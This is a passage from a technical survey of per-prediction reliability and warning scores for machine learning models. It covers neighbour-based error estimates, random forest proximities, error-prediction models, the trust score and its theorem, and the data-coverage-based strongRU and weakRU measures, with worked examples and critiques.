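Local accuracy and label agreement are more closely related for classes than for quantities. If the model predicts the same class for the query and all its neighbours, the two measures are equal, because the model is right about a neighbour exactly when that neighbour's label matches the query's predicted class. They differ where the model's decision boundary crosses the neighbourhood. Suppose five of ten neighbours are positive and five negative, and the model classifies all ten correctly. Local accuracy is 100%, but label agreement is 50% whichever class the model predicts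 for the query. If the boundary really is sharp and the model has found it, local accuracy is the better guide to the prediction's reliability.

All three measures are noisy when k is small. If a model is wrong on 20% of the cases in some region, it has a 33% chance of being right on all five neighbours of a query there. With 20 neighbours the chance falls to about 1%, but the neighbours are further away and may be less informative about the query.

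### How the three compare on real predictions

Briesemeister and colleagues wanted to give users an error range instead of an abstract score. They rank the query's score among the scores of the training cases, collect the model's errors on training cases with similar ranks, and use the quantiles of those errors as the limits of an interval. To evaluate a score, they take the correlation between interval width and absolute error and divide it by the highest correlation possible with the same widths and errors. The result is 1 for a perfect score and about 0 for an uninformative one.

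They first fitted linear regression to synthetic data with both straight and curved relations. With more than 100 training cases, CONFINE averaged 0.22 and CONFIVE only 0.05. A straight line cannot follow the curves, so its errors are concentrated in certain places, which CONFINE can presumably detect. CONFIVE also reacts to trends that the model fits well. With 100 training cases or fewer, CONFINE's average was only 0.05.

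The real data covered two tasks. The first was predicting how strongly peptides (short protein fragments) bind to certain immune system molecules. The second was predicting the activity of chemicals, usually from much smaller data sets. The researchers used linear regression and then a more flexible method, support vector regression. They also tested a density score (the number of training cases near the query) and a bagging score (the spread of predictions among models trained on resampled data).

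| Score | Peptides, linear | Chemicals, linear | Peptides, flexible | Chemicals, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONFINE | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| CONFIVE | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| DiffNN | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Number of neighbours | 0.10 | −0.03 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Bagging | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.15 |

CONFINE did well most consistently, but the three local measures differed little on the peptides, so the sharp contrasts in the constructed examples may be uncommon in practice. All the correlations are low, but keeping only the predictions with the narrowest CONFINE intervals still cut the mean squared error by 39% for the peptides with linear regression and by 9% for the chemicals. Selecting by DiffNN instead raised the error for the chemicals by 14%.

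### Errors on cases the model has already seen

CONFINE can use the model's errors on its own training cases or errors from cross-validation. The choice is decisive for an overfitted model. For example, a model that returns the outcome of the nearest training case has zero training error, because every training case is its own nearest neighbour. If CONFINE uses training errors, every query passes the local fit test. A large neural network trained until its loss is nearly zero has the same problem.

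Cross-validation gives each training case an error from a model trained without that case, but the developers have to train several models, each on slightly less data than the final one. They can instead set aside some labelled cases and look for the query's neighbours among those, but the neighbours will then be fewer and further away.

A random forest provides held-out errors without further training. Each tree is trained on n cases drawn at random, with replacement, from the n training cases, so it leaves out any given case about 37% of the time. The trees that did not use a case can make an "out-of-bag" prediction for it. These predictions have a small flaw, which Lu and Hardin point out in *A Unified Framework for Random Forest Prediction Error Estimation* (2019). They come from fewer trees than a prediction for a new query, so their errors resemble those of a smaller forest.

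How misleading training errors are as a guide to reliability depends on the model. If a forest predicts a quantity and each tree splits until every leaf, or final group, contains one training case, each tree perfectly predicts the cases it was trained on. Only the 37% of trees that weren't trained on a given case contribute to its error, so its training error is about 0.37 times its out-of-bag error. Training errors are therefore far too low, but they still show which regions are easy and which are difficult. They can't show this when a model fits every training case exactly, because they are all zero.

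*Site-specific Deterministic Temperature and Humidity Forecasts with Explainable and Reliable Machine Learning* (Han, Leeuwenburg and Murphy, 2024) applies a local fit test based on training errors to weather forecasts at 11 Australian sites. The model, a sequence of decision trees, adjusts regional forecasts to each site. The test flags a forecast if the average error on its three nearest training cases is more than twice the 90th percentile of all training errors. Han and colleagues report that flagged forecasts had a typical error 0.6 to 1.5 times greater than average, and that the test was effective at a wide range of sites. Training errors were apparently good enough for this model, which did not fit every training case exactly.

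### Neighbours chosen by a random forest

A random forest also has its own measure of similarity. Each tree sorts the query into a leaf with some of the training cases and predicts their average outcome. The forest averages over trees, so its prediction is a weighted average of training outcomes. Suppose there are two trees, and the query shares a leaf with cases A and B in one and with B, C, D and E in the other. A gets a weight of ½ × ½ = 0.25, B gets 0.25 + ½ × ¼ = 0.375, and C, D and E get 0.125 each. These weights, known as proximities, add up to 1. Features that don't help predict the outcome rarely determine a split, so they affect proximities much less than they affect Euclidean distances.

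Rosaler, Vamvourellis and colleagues (2023), in *Enhanced Local Explainability and Trust Scores with Random Forest Proximities*, used proximities to judge predictions of US corporate bond prices. Their score for a prediction is the average of the forest's absolute errors on the training trades, weighted by each trade's proximity to the case being predicted. The score was 36.67 for one inaccurate prediction and 7.23 for an accurate one, compared with a training average of 18.27. Across the test set, the average error rose with the score, which is better evidence than two chosen examples. The score uses the forest's training errors, but these can still rank predictions.

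*Localized Uncertainty Quantification in Random Forests via Proximities* (Rhodes, Brown and Wilkinson, 2025) replaces the training errors with out-of-bag errors. For classification, one of its scores adds up the proximities of the training cases that the forest classifies correctly out of bag. If the forest misclassifies only B in the example above, the query scores 1 − 0.375 = 0.625, which a user can read as an expected accuracy.

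Their other classification score, label agreement, compares the query's k highest proximities to cases of one class with its k highest proximities to cases of all other classes. They tested both scores on 72 data sets, measuring the accuracy of the accepted predictions averaged over all acceptance rates. Label agreement reached 0.965, the neighbours' accuracy 0.932, and the gap between the forest's two highest class probabilities 0.929. The new label-agreement score barely improves on an older one based on proximities, which reached 0.964.

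This result concerns classification, where local error and label agreement often coincide, so it may not contradict the case for local error. The two measures differ near a decision boundary, where label agreement depends on the class the model predicted for the query but the neighbours' accuracy does not. This may explain label agreement's advantage.

When the prediction is a quantity, Rhodes and colleagues build an interval from the out-of-bag errors of the query's neighbours. About 200 neighbours were generally enough for the intervals to contain the true outcome about as often as intended. If the neighbourhood includes the whole training set, every query gets an interval of the same width. On 35 data sets, the local intervals scored 1.97 on a measure that combines width and coverage, against 1.85 for intervals based on all the errors. But the measure has only a small penalty for missed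 outcomes. An interval meant to contain the true outcome 95% of the time that does so only 85% of the time misses three times as often as it should, yet the penalty is the same as for being 10% wider.

### A second model to predict the errors

Averaging the neighbours' errors is a simple way to predict the model's error on the query. In *Improving Reliability Estimation for Individual Numeric Predictions*, Adomavicius and Wang (2022) instead train a second model to estimate the absolute error of the first model's prediction from the case's inputs. The second model can use any regression method, and the first can be of any kind. On several real data sets, this approach estimated reliability significantly better than earlier methods, especially for more complex prediction tasks.

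The second model probably has an advantage over a fixed neighbourhood because it can learn which features matter for the error. If a model with 30 inputs does badly only when one of them is high, a neighbourhood based on all 30 will mix good and bad cases, but a decision tree can separate them with a single split. The estimate is also in the same units as the outcome, so anyone can easily compare it with the actual error once the outcome is known.

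Han and colleagues tried such a tree on their weather model. In one example, the average error was 0.67 overall but 0.90 for a range of wind speeds at certain hours. Those cases made up 13.5% of the data and 18.2% of the total error. Across the sites, the tree flagged about 7% of forecasts, and their typical error was 1.1 to 1.7 times greater than average. This excess was somewhat larger than with the test on three neighbours. Both methods used training errors, so the size of the groups may explain the difference, as each of the tree's high-error groups had to contain at least 1% of the data.

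Barreto, de Castro and colleagues (2026), in *Locus*, predict a high quantile of the loss instead of its average. They split a set of held-out cases in two, fit a model of the loss to one half, and use the other half to adjust it so that the actual loss stays below the predicted limit in, say, 90% of cases. In one illustration, a straight line fitted to curved data has large errors in places where the outcomes hardly vary, and the predicted limit is high there. The line is an example of the biased model from the table above.

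An error model has few errors to learn from in regions far from the data. Locus deals with this by building a density test into the error model. It measures the distance to the 50th nearest of the cases used to fit the error model, and when that distance is large, it chooses a more pessimistic estimate of the loss.

An error model can also use evidence other than the case's original inputs. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) describes a method for predicting missing scores in a table of AI models' benchmark results. The method estimates the error of each prediction from how much evidence the table contains for the missing score and how much alternative predictors disagree. To get a 90% interval, it divides each past error by its estimate and takes the 90th percentile of these ratios. If that percentile is 2 and the estimated error for a new score is 3 points, the interval is the prediction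 plus or minus 6 points.

An error model can predict only the typical size of the noise in a single outcome. Briesemeister and colleagues suggest that if a second model could also predict the direction of an error, developers could correct the prediction instead of flagging it.

### The trust score step by step

The trust score of Jiang and colleagues compares the predicted class with the labels of nearby cases and never uses the model's errors. It begins by cleaning the training set. For each class, the method measures the distance from every case to its k-th nearest neighbour within that class, and removes a chosen share α of the cases, those with the largest distances. The remaining cases approximate the dense region of the class. The score for a query is then

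trust score = (distance to the nearest remaining case of any other class) / (distance to the nearest remaining case of the predicted class)

A score of 2 means that the closest competing class is twice as far away as the predicted one. A score below 1 means that some other class is closer.

The cleaning matters because a single stray case can determine a nearest distance. Suppose a query is 1 unit from the predicted class, 4 units from the nearest typical case of another class, and 0.5 units from a mislabelled case of that other class. The score is 0.5 without cleaning and 4 if cleaning removes the mislabelled case. Cleaning can also remove a small but genuine group, and queries from that group may then get low scores. Jiang and colleagues used k = 10 and chose α by cross-validation.

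### What the theorem promises

Their main result, Theorem 4, describes when the score shows whether the model agrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier. With enough training data, the following holds with high probability for all queries and all classifiers at once:

- if the trust score is less than 1 − γ − e₁, the model disagrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier;
- if 1 divided by the trust score is less than 1 − γ − e₂, the model agrees with it.

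Here γ is a safety margin, and e₁ and e₂ allow for errors in locating the dense regions. For a given query, both allowances shrink as the training set grows. If they are negligible and γ is 0.2, a score below 0.8 means disagreement and a score above 1.25 means agreement. The theorem is inconclusive for scores between those values.

As the example of the 100 identical patients showed, a prediction can be right or wrong whether or not it agrees with the optimal classifier.

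The theorem also assumes that if a query is closer to one class's dense region than to another's by more than the margin, the closer class is more probable. This is a strong assumption because it must hold everywhere in the input space, including places with no data. It already contains much of the theorem's conclusion, and the training data cannot confirm it for queries far from any training example.

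The method is also limited by how much data it needs. Ignoring logarithmic factors, one part of the bound on the error in locating a dense region shrinks like n^(−1/(2D)), where n is the number of cases and D is the number of dimensions. Halving that part takes 2^(2D) times as many cases, or about a million times as many with 10 dimensions. But if the data lie close to a surface with only d dimensions, d replaces D in the formula, so 16 times as many cases are enough when d is 2. The method works without being given the surface's shape.

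### How the trust score performed

Jiang and colleagues tested the trust score on five standard tabular data sets with neural networks, random forests and logistic regression. They checked how often the model was right on the queries with the highest scores and how often it was wrong on those with the lowest. The trust score consistently did better than the model's own confidence on both measures. It also did better than a ratio of the distances to the two nearest classes, which ignores the model's prediction. As they trained one network for longer and its accuracy rose, the trust score's advantage over confidence shrank.

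On images the gains were small or absent. The researchers measured distances between the networks' internal representations of digits, house numbers and everyday objects. The cleaning step and the choice among the last layers made little difference. They called the result on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of objects, "essentially a negative result". The network was right on only 70% of the test images, so there were plenty of errors to find. One possible reason for the poor result is that CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, compared with 5,000 in the ten-class CIFAR-10. With so many classes, almost any image may also be close to some wrong class.

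### When a ratio hides distance

A query 0.5 units from the predicted class and 2 units from the nearest other class has a trust score of 4. A query 50 units from the predicted class and 200 units from the nearest other class has the same score, although it may resemble nothing in the training data. The score is a ratio of the two distances, so it doesn't reflect absolute distance, which a density test depends on.

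This objection is weaker for extremely remote queries. As a query moves away from all the data, both distances grow by similar amounts, so their ratio approaches 1. Distances of 50 and 200 are possible only if some cases of the predicted class are at least 150 units from every case of the other class. When the classes are close together, a very remote query therefore gets a mediocre score. A query on the boundary between two classes gets the same score, and only a density test can distinguish the remote query from the boundary one.

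CONFINE and CONFIVE have a similar weakness, because every query has k nearest cases however far away they are. Briesemeister and colleagues argue that the nearest cases to a remote query usually lie in sparse regions too, where the model's errors tend to be larger. CONFINE may therefore flag a remote query, but it fails if the model happens to fit those outlying cases well. It is safer to run a density test first and use the local measures only on the queries that pass.

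### Learning how to weigh the neighbours

*Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2022) replaces the fixed ratio with a learned rule called NeighborAgg. For each class, it finds the K nearest training cases and converts each distance d into a similarity, exp(−d). A small neural network takes these similarities and the model's class probabilities as input, and learns from separate validation cases to predict the true class. The probability it gives to the model's chosen class is the reliability score. The network can learn how many neighbours to use for each class and when to rely on the model's confidence instead.

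Xiong and colleagues used AUROC to compare NeighborAgg with confidence and the trust score on three tabular tasks: recognising letters, classifying land cover from satellite data, and predicting credit card default.

| Task | Model | Confidence | Trust score | NeighborAgg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | Logistic regression | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Letters | Random forest | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
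| Letters | Neural network | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Land cover | Logistic regression | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Land cover | Random forest | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Land cover | Neural network | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Card default | Logistic regression | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Card default | Random forest | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Card default | Neural network | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The trust score beat confidence in only three of the nine comparisons, a much weaker result than in the original tests. Two of the three were for logistic regression, whose straight boundaries miss patterns that neighbours can reveal. A random forest already works like a weighted vote among neighbours, so the trust score adds less. The trust score did worst on card default, where people with similar records often have different outcomes, so the label of the single nearest case is largely due to chance.

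The results on images also differed from those of Jiang and colleagues. The trust score beat confidence on handwritten digits (0.96 against 0.90) and on CIFAR-10 (0.87 against 0.84), and tied with it on pictures of clothing. Whether the score helps seems to depend more on the particular model and representation than on whether the data are tables or images.

NeighborAgg scored higher than confidence in all nine tabular comparisons, though the rounded scores are equal for card default with a random forest. Neighbours and confidence evidently carry different information. On the land cover data, the more weight the network gave the model's probability for a class, the less it tended to give the neighbours (a correlation of −0.90).

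The similarities also depend on absolute distance. Distances of 0.5 and 2 become 0.61 and 0.14, while distances of 50 and 200 both become practically zero. But a query far from the training data may still not trigger a warning. When all the similarities are close to zero, only the model's own probabilities still affect the score, and these may be close to certainty far from the data. The network also has few examples from which to learn that predictions for remote queries are less reliable, because the validation cases come from the same population as the training set.

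## Two warning measures computed from the data alone

Shahbazi and Asudeh combine a density test with label disagreement in two scores that don't use the model. They imagine a banker who receives the prediction "poor chance of repayment" for a loan applicant, along with a warning about the training data and a breakdown showing whether the problem is a lack of similar applicants or conflicting outcomes among them. They named the scores SDT and WDT (strong and weak distrust measure) in their preprint, then renamed them strongRU and weakRU in the VLDB Journal (2024), where RU stands for representation and uncertainty. The formulas are the same, and a higher score always means a less reliable prediction.

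### Data coverage

The scores build on database research into data coverage, which means having enough cases of every relevant kind. This is unrelated to the coverage of a prediction set. Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish study tables of categories such as sex, race and marital status in *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (2018). A pattern fixes some of these values and leaves the rest open, as in "Hispanic, female, any marital status". It is covered if enough cases match it, and they suggest a threshold of about 30, a rule of thumb from statistics.

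If a pattern has too few cases, so does every narrower version of it, so the list includes only the broadest patterns that fall short. Suppose the minimum is 30 cases, and a data set has 12 widowed Hispanic women but at least 30 widowed women, 30 Hispanic women and 30 widowed Hispanics. The combination of all three values then goes on the list. In a study of real criminal records, gaps of this kind could lead a model to predict that every widowed Hispanic woman was highly likely to reoffend. A classifier did acceptably on a random test set but badly on minority groups, and filling the gaps improved its performance on those groups.

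A data set usually can't cover every combination of attribute values. Ten yes-or-no attributes have 1,024 combinations, and a data set of 10,000 cases can have 30 cases each for at most 333 of them. Even listing the gaps can be impractical. Asudeh and colleagues construct examples in which the list grows exponentially, reaching 184,776 entries for a table with only 20 cases and 20 yes-or-no attributes. Some gaps are harmless because the combination hardly exists, such as teenagers with graduate degrees. Asudeh and colleagues want an expert to remove these from the list.

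*Identifying Insufficient Data Coverage for Ordinal Continuous-Valued Attributes* (Asudeh, Shahbazi and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to numerical data. Here a query is covered if at least k training cases lie within a fixed radius of it, as the survey *Representation Bias in Data* (2022) explains. *Identifying Insufficient Data Coverage in Databases with Multiple Relations* (Lin, Guan and colleagues) deals with data spread over several tables.

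Data coverage is an absolute count, unlike the representation rate, which compares a group's size with that of the largest group. *Explanatory Debiasing* (2025) gives an example with 150 patients with moderately severe illness. Their representation rate is 0.30, so the largest group has 500 patients. If the coverage threshold is 200, the group is too small. If the hospital collected ten times as many records of every kind, the rate would still be 0.30, but the group would have 1,500 patients, well above the threshold.

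Gaps are common in image data too. *Coverage-aware Semantic Representation Learning for Underrepresented Visual Concepts* (2026) measures how well training sets cover each pair of a class and a visual concept. On its scale, coverage was below 0.05 for 27% of the pairs in a set of faces, 67% in a set of birds and 34% in a set of skin lesions. Lower coverage was associated with weaker internal representations of the concept.

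Shahbazi and Asudeh criticized data coverage as a warning for a single query because it ignores the outcomes of similar cases and gives only a yes or no. Two almost identical queries on either side of the limit therefore get opposite answers.

### Turning a distance into an outlier score

Their density test starts with the radius of the query's neighbourhood, which is the distance from the query to its k-th nearest neighbour. A radius of 0.3 might be ordinary in one data set and extreme in another, so they compare it with the radii of the training cases. The query's rank r is the share of training cases whose radius is no larger than the query's.

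They then need to know how high a rank has to be before the query counts as an outlier. An expert estimates what share of the training set consists of outliers. If the estimate is 20%, the boundary should be at a rank of about 0.8. Because this is only an estimate, they describe the boundary by a normal curve with mean μ = 0.8 and a standard deviation σ. The outlier score is the probability that the boundary is at or below the query's rank:

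outlier score = Φ((r − μ)/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z. Instead of jumping from 0 to 1 at a fixed limit, the score rises smoothly.

Shahbazi and Asudeh work through an example with ten training cases, two inputs and k = 2. The radii of the training cases, in increasing order, are 0.082, 0.147, 0.147, 0.161, 0.183, 0.183, 0.191, 0.191, 0.247 and 0.372. The query is at (0.81, 0.76). Its nearest training cases are at (0.61, 0.58) and (0.55, 0.64), and the second is 0.286 away. Nine of the ten training radii are no larger than 0.286, so the rank is 0.9. With 20% expected outliers and σ = 0.1, the outlier score is Φ((0.9 − 0.8)/0.1) = Φ(1) = 0.84.

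### Adding the neighbours' outcomes

For problems with two classes, the measure of label disagreement is the entropy of the neighbours' labels:

entropy = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where p is the share of neighbours in one of the classes. Entropy is 0 if all the neighbours agree and 1 if they split evenly. Shahbazi and Asudeh treat it as the probability that the query is in an uncertain region. The strong measure is the probability that the query is both an outlier and in an uncertain region, and the weak measure is the probability that at least one of these holds:

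strong = outlier score × uncertainty score

weak = outlier score + uncertainty score − strong

The ten-case example has no labels, so suppose that a query in a larger data set has the same outlier score, 0.84, and that the labels of its ten nearest neighbours split 7 to 3. The entropy of that split is 0.88. The strong measure is 0.84 × 0.88 = 0.74, and the weak measure is 0.84 + 0.88 − 0.74 = 0.98.

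Shahbazi and Asudeh call a high score on the weak measure a yellow flag, which users may ignore when little is at stake. They call a high score on the strong measure a red flag, and advise users to discard the prediction or treat it with extra caution.

With three or more classes, entropy can exceed 1. When the outcome is a quantity, the spread of outcomes is measured as the sum of squared differences from the neighbours' average, which has no upper limit. Both measures are converted into probabilities in the same way as the radius. Each value is ranked among the values for the training cases, and a normal curve centred on 1 minus the expected share of uncertain regions is then applied.

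Users therefore have to choose k, the two expected shares and the widths of the two curves. The defaults are k = 10, shares of 10% and standard deviations of 0.1. Shahbazi and Asudeh choose k and the outlier share from the data by trying a grid of values. For each pair of values, they label the cases with the largest radii as outliers and compare them with an equal number of cases with the next largest radii. They prefer the values that separate these two groups most clearly. To choose the share of uncertain regions, they sort the training cases by uncertainty and look for the point where it drops sharply, usually after the top 10–15%. Neither procedure uses the errors of any model, so the scores are independent of the model, but a score of 0.7, for example, does not correspond to a particular error rate.

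### Answering queries quickly and without the data

Comparing a query with every training case would take too long in a large system. Before any query arrives, Shahbazi and Asudeh build an index for finding nearest neighbours, compute the radius and uncertainty of every training case, and sort both lists. For a new query, the program uses the index to find the k nearest neighbours, then finds the query's rank in each list by binary search. Binary search halves the remaining list at each step, so a list of 100,000 radii takes about 17 steps. Finding the neighbours takes most of the time.

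In tests on an ordinary computer, query time hardly changed as the training set grew from 50 to 100,000 cases. Preparing 100,000 cases took less than a second. Preparation took longer with more attributes, but still under three seconds with 20. These tests don't show how the index performs on data such as the text collection, which has 20,958 columns. Indexes for exact nearest neighbours generally lose much of their advantage with that many dimensions.

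After preparation, the method can also work without the training data. Developers generate artificial queries, compute their radii and uncertainties from the training data, and train two regression models to predict these values. The artificial queries need no true outcomes, so developers can generate as many as they like. They double the number until each model's error is below a chosen limit. In the worst case, the number needed grows exponentially with the number of attributes, but Shahbazi and Asudeh needed far fewer in practice. A hospital that buys a risk model could receive the two regression models and the sorted lists instead of the patient records.

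### Errors at high and low scores

A random test set contains few outliers, which makes it hard to measure how often models fail on them. Shahbazi and Asudeh therefore began with artificial data, where they could compute the true label anywhere. They made 60 data sets of 1,000 training cases each, with two inputs that rise and fall together. For the true class boundaries, they used four shapes, including a cat, in different positions. They tested on 6,400 points spread evenly over the whole square, including the areas with no training cases.

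They also used seven real data sets:

| Task | Test queries |
|---|---|
| Altitude of roads in Denmark | 6,400 points spread evenly, with true altitudes from an online service |
| Default on credit cards in Taiwan | Random held-out cases |
| House prices around Seattle | Held-out cases plus outliers |
| Diamond prices | Held-out cases plus outliers |
| Whether income exceeds $50,000 | Held-out cases plus outliers |
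| Online posts about real or simulated vehicles | Held-out cases plus outliers |
| Handwritten 4s and 9s | Held-out cases plus outliers |

For classification, they tried logistic regression, nearest neighbours, neural networks, random forests and support vector machines. For predicting quantities, they tried a penalised linear regression, decision trees and nearest neighbours, and later a deep network for the diamonds. They sorted the test queries by score into bins 0.1 wide and measured the model's performance in each bin.

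Errors generally became more common or larger as the scores rose, with every kind of model. In one artificial example with the cat-shaped boundary, logistic regression's F1 score fell almost to zero for strong scores between 0.5 and 0.6. On the posts and digits, the networks were more than 95% accurate in every bin, but false positives became more frequent at high scores.

For four of the real data sets, they report the correlation between score and performance across the bins. For income, the correlation with accuracy was −0.88 for both measures. For the other three, the correlations with mean squared error were as follows:

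| Data set | Strong measure | Weak measure |
|---|---|---|
| Road altitude | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| House prices | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Diamond prices | 0.78 | 0.88 |

Moving the bin boundaries made no meaningful difference. But these correlations are between averages, so they are weak evidence of how well a score ranks single predictions. Suppose ten bins hold equal numbers of queries, and the error rate rises steadily from 5% in the lowest bin to 14% in the highest. The correlation across the bins is 1, but the AUROC is only 0.60, not far above the 0.5 of a random ranking. Shahbazi and Asudeh do not report AUROC, so their results show that errors increase with the scores, but not that a user could find most of the errors by using the scores.

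The charts for road altitude and house prices come from a nearest-neighbour model, which predicts from the outcomes of nearby cases. Its errors therefore depend on how far away those cases are and how much their outcomes differ. Shahbazi and Asudeh say that the other models gave similar results, and the results from the deep network for diamonds support this.

#### The added outliers

In five of the seven real data sets, the researchers removed the outliers from each sample, split the rest into training and test sets, and then added all the outliers to the test set. The training set therefore lost the few cases that might have helped the model with unusual queries. This procedure could have caused some of the errors at high scores.

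In the journal version, Shahbazi and Asudeh acknowledge this problem and describe another experiment. They drew two separate samples, kept the outliers in the one used for training, and took extra outliers for the test set only from the other. The results on the income, credit card, house and diamond datasets were consistent with the earlier ones. This answers the objection about training well.

The test sets still contained more outliers than a user would normally encounter. Including extra outliers is reasonable for measuring the error rate within a bin, because three queries would give a very rough estimate. But the results don't show how many warnings a bank would see in a month, or what share of its errors those warnings would catch. If only 1% of real applicants have high scores, a warning that is always right could still miss most of the errors.

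### Comparisons with other warnings

Shahbazi and Asudeh compared their measures with several alternatives on an artificial two-dimensional data set with three classes, each forming its own cluster. The model was a naive Bayes classifier, which fits a bell-shaped distribution to each class.

In areas far from all three clouds, the classifier still gave one class a probability close to 1, so the entropy of its probabilities, a common measure of uncertainty in active learning, was low there too. But the weak measure flagged these areas. The paper also reports that conformal prediction, which produces prediction sets, gave a remote query a single class with no sign of doubt.

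For data coverage, they required 50 training cases within a radius of 0.08. This flagged the remote areas but not the boundaries between classes, where training cases were plentiful but had mixed labels. The warning also jumped from none to full at the edge of each cloud, whereas their own scores changed gradually.

These comparisons illustrate how the methods differ, but they do not show that the new measures are better at finding errors. Shahbazi and Asudeh judge the alternatives by whether they flag remote queries and mixed neighbourhoods, which the new measures are designed to flag. A fairer comparison would count the errors each method detects at the same acceptance rate.

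They also replaced the Euclidean distance in their measures with other distances, which gave similar maps of the scores, though only on data with two inputs. Two standard outlier detection methods gave almost the same results as the radius on the income and road data. When training cases were spread evenly over the square, the strong measure stayed low everywhere because no area was sparse. The weak measure then mostly reflected label disagreement and still corresponded well to the model's errors.

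### Problems with the scale

The formulas give the following scores for two-class problems with the default settings. A "crowded" query has a typical radius, with a rank of 0.5. A "remote" query has a larger radius than any training case, so its rank is 1.

| Query | Neighbours' labels | Outlier score | Entropy | Strong | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded | 10 to 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
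| Crowded | 9 to 1 | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.47 |
| Crowded | 7 to 3 | 0.00 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.88 |
| Remote | 10 to 0 | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.84 |
| Remote | 7 to 3 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.98 |

Entropy is not the probability of an error. If nine of ten neighbours share a label and a model predicts that label, it has about a 10% chance of being wrong, assuming the neighbours are representative. The entropy is 0.47, almost five times as large. If the model predicts the other label, it is probably wrong, but the entropy is still 0.47. Shahbazi and Asudeh say that any measure of uncertainty can replace entropy. The share of neighbours outside the majority would be easier to interpret, but it would not help when the model predicts the minority label.

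With the default settings, the outlier score cannot exceed 0.84. A query with a larger radius than every training case has a rank of 1, so its score is Φ((1 − 0.9)/0.1) = Φ(1) = 0.84. According to both versions, such a query should be an outlier, which suggests a score close to 1. The score is lower because 16% of the normal curve lies above a rank of 1, where no boundary can be. The journal version keeps these defaults and does not discuss the limit. Dividing every outlier score by 0.84 would largely fix this.

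The limit affects how queries are ranked. A remote query with unanimous neighbours cannot have a weak score above 0.84, but a crowded query with a 7 to 3 split gets 0.88. Someone who sets aside the queries with the highest weak scores would therefore set aside the crowded one first, even if the remote one resembled nothing in the training data. The two separate components, which Shahbazi and Asudeh want users to see, are more informative here than the combined score.

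Ranks also discard distance, so once a query's radius exceeds the largest in the training set, moving it further away does not change its rank. A loan applicant slightly richer than anyone in the data could get the same outlier score as one whose income was mistakenly entered with three extra zeros. The definitions allow other outlier detectors, and one that uses distance could separate these two applicants.

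A rank is relative, like the representation rate, so it can miss a general lack of data. Suppose a bank keeps only a random tenth of its training cases. All the radii grow, but a typical query still has a typical rank, so its outlier score hardly changes. The older idea of data coverage is better at detecting this loss, because it tests for a set number of cases, such as 50, within a fixed radius.

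#### Relative uncertainty

The measure of uncertainty is also relative when the outcome is a quantity. Schultz and colleagues shuffled the outcomes, which makes every neighbourhood noisy. But a neighbourhood with typical noise still has a rank of 0.5 and an uncertainty score of Φ(−4), which is practically zero. The weak measure would therefore give no warning for an ordinary query, although no model could predict its outcome from the inputs. With two equally common classes, shuffling would give most neighbourhoods an entropy close to 1 and cause warnings almost everywhere.

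Shahbazi and Asudeh defend this in the preprint by assuming that a model trained on the data is accurate overall, because otherwise nobody would deploy it. A query whose neighbourhood is no more uncertain than most should then be safe. The assumption is fair for a well-tested model, but it means that the absence of a warning is reassuring only if someone has checked the model's average accuracy.

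Ties cause another problem with three or more classes. The rank is the fraction of training cases whose entropy is no larger than the query's. In an easy problem, 95% of the training cases might have unanimous neighbours and therefore an entropy of 0. A query with unanimous neighbours would then have a rank of 0.95 and, with the default settings, an uncertainty score of Φ(0.5) = 0.69, so the safest possible neighbourhood would look risky. Counting only training cases with strictly smaller entropy would fix this by giving the query a rank of 0.

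### Whether the two components are independent

The probability that two events both occur equals the product of their probabilities only if the events are independent. In the preprint, Shahbazi and Asudeh simply state that being an outlier and being in an uncertain region are independent. This may not hold, because in a sparse region the k nearest neighbours cover a larger area, which is more likely to include cases from both sides of a class boundary.

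The journal version answers with an analogy to a bag of paired, biased coins, in which a coin that favours heads tends to have a partner that also favours heads. If someone draws a pair whose chances of heads are 0.8 and 0.75, the result of one toss has no effect on the other, even though the biases are correlated across the bag. A query corresponds to a pair of coins, and its two scores correspond to their biases. Shahbazi and Asudeh add that the correlation between the two scores was minimal in their experiments.

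The analogy shows that correlated scores are compatible with independent events. But it assumes the point in dispute, because whether a query is an outlier is not random like a coin toss. The query's radius is fixed, and only the boundary for outliers is uncertain. Independence therefore means that knowing the error in the estimated share of outliers would not help us predict the error in the estimated share of uncertain regions. That may be a sensible convention, but a correlation between scores cannot confirm it.

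The practical effect depends on the scores. For the worked example, with scores of 0.84 and 0.88, the strong measure would be between 0.72 and 0.84 under any form of dependence, and the weak measure between 0.88 and 1. If both scores are 0.5, the strong measure could be anything from 0 to 0.5, compared with 0.25 under independence. This matters little to users who only want to rank queries, since they can treat the product as a convenient way to give high scores only when both problems are present.

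### A warning that holds for every model

Shahbazi and Asudeh regard their scores as a property of the data set, so they suggest including them in the "nutritional labels" and data sheets that accompany published data sets. Their view is correct in a literal sense, because the formulas determine the score for a query once the data, the distance and the settings are fixed. Replacing a random forest with a neural network doesn't change the score.

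The warning can also change with the choice of distance measure and settings, which the data alone do not determine. For images and text, the distances come from embeddings, usually produced by another model. Shahbazi and Asudeh accept that their scores can be only as accurate as these embeddings. Two publishers could attach different warnings to the same photographs because they used different networks to compare them.

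Whether a warning is justified also depends on the model. A linear model may be reliable far from the training data if the relation really is linear, and a model that has found a sharp boundary may be reliable where neighbouring points have different labels. Shahbazi and Asudeh largely concede this by recommending their measures as an addition to model-based methods. When the target is a quantity, the uncertainty score, like CONFIVE, cannot distinguish a steep trend from noise.

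A high outlier score does not show that a model was never trained on anything similar to the query if the score is computed from only part of the training data. Developers often start with a network trained on millions of general images and adapt it with a few thousand of their own. A query that gets a high score because it is far from those few thousand may still resemble many of the earlier images.

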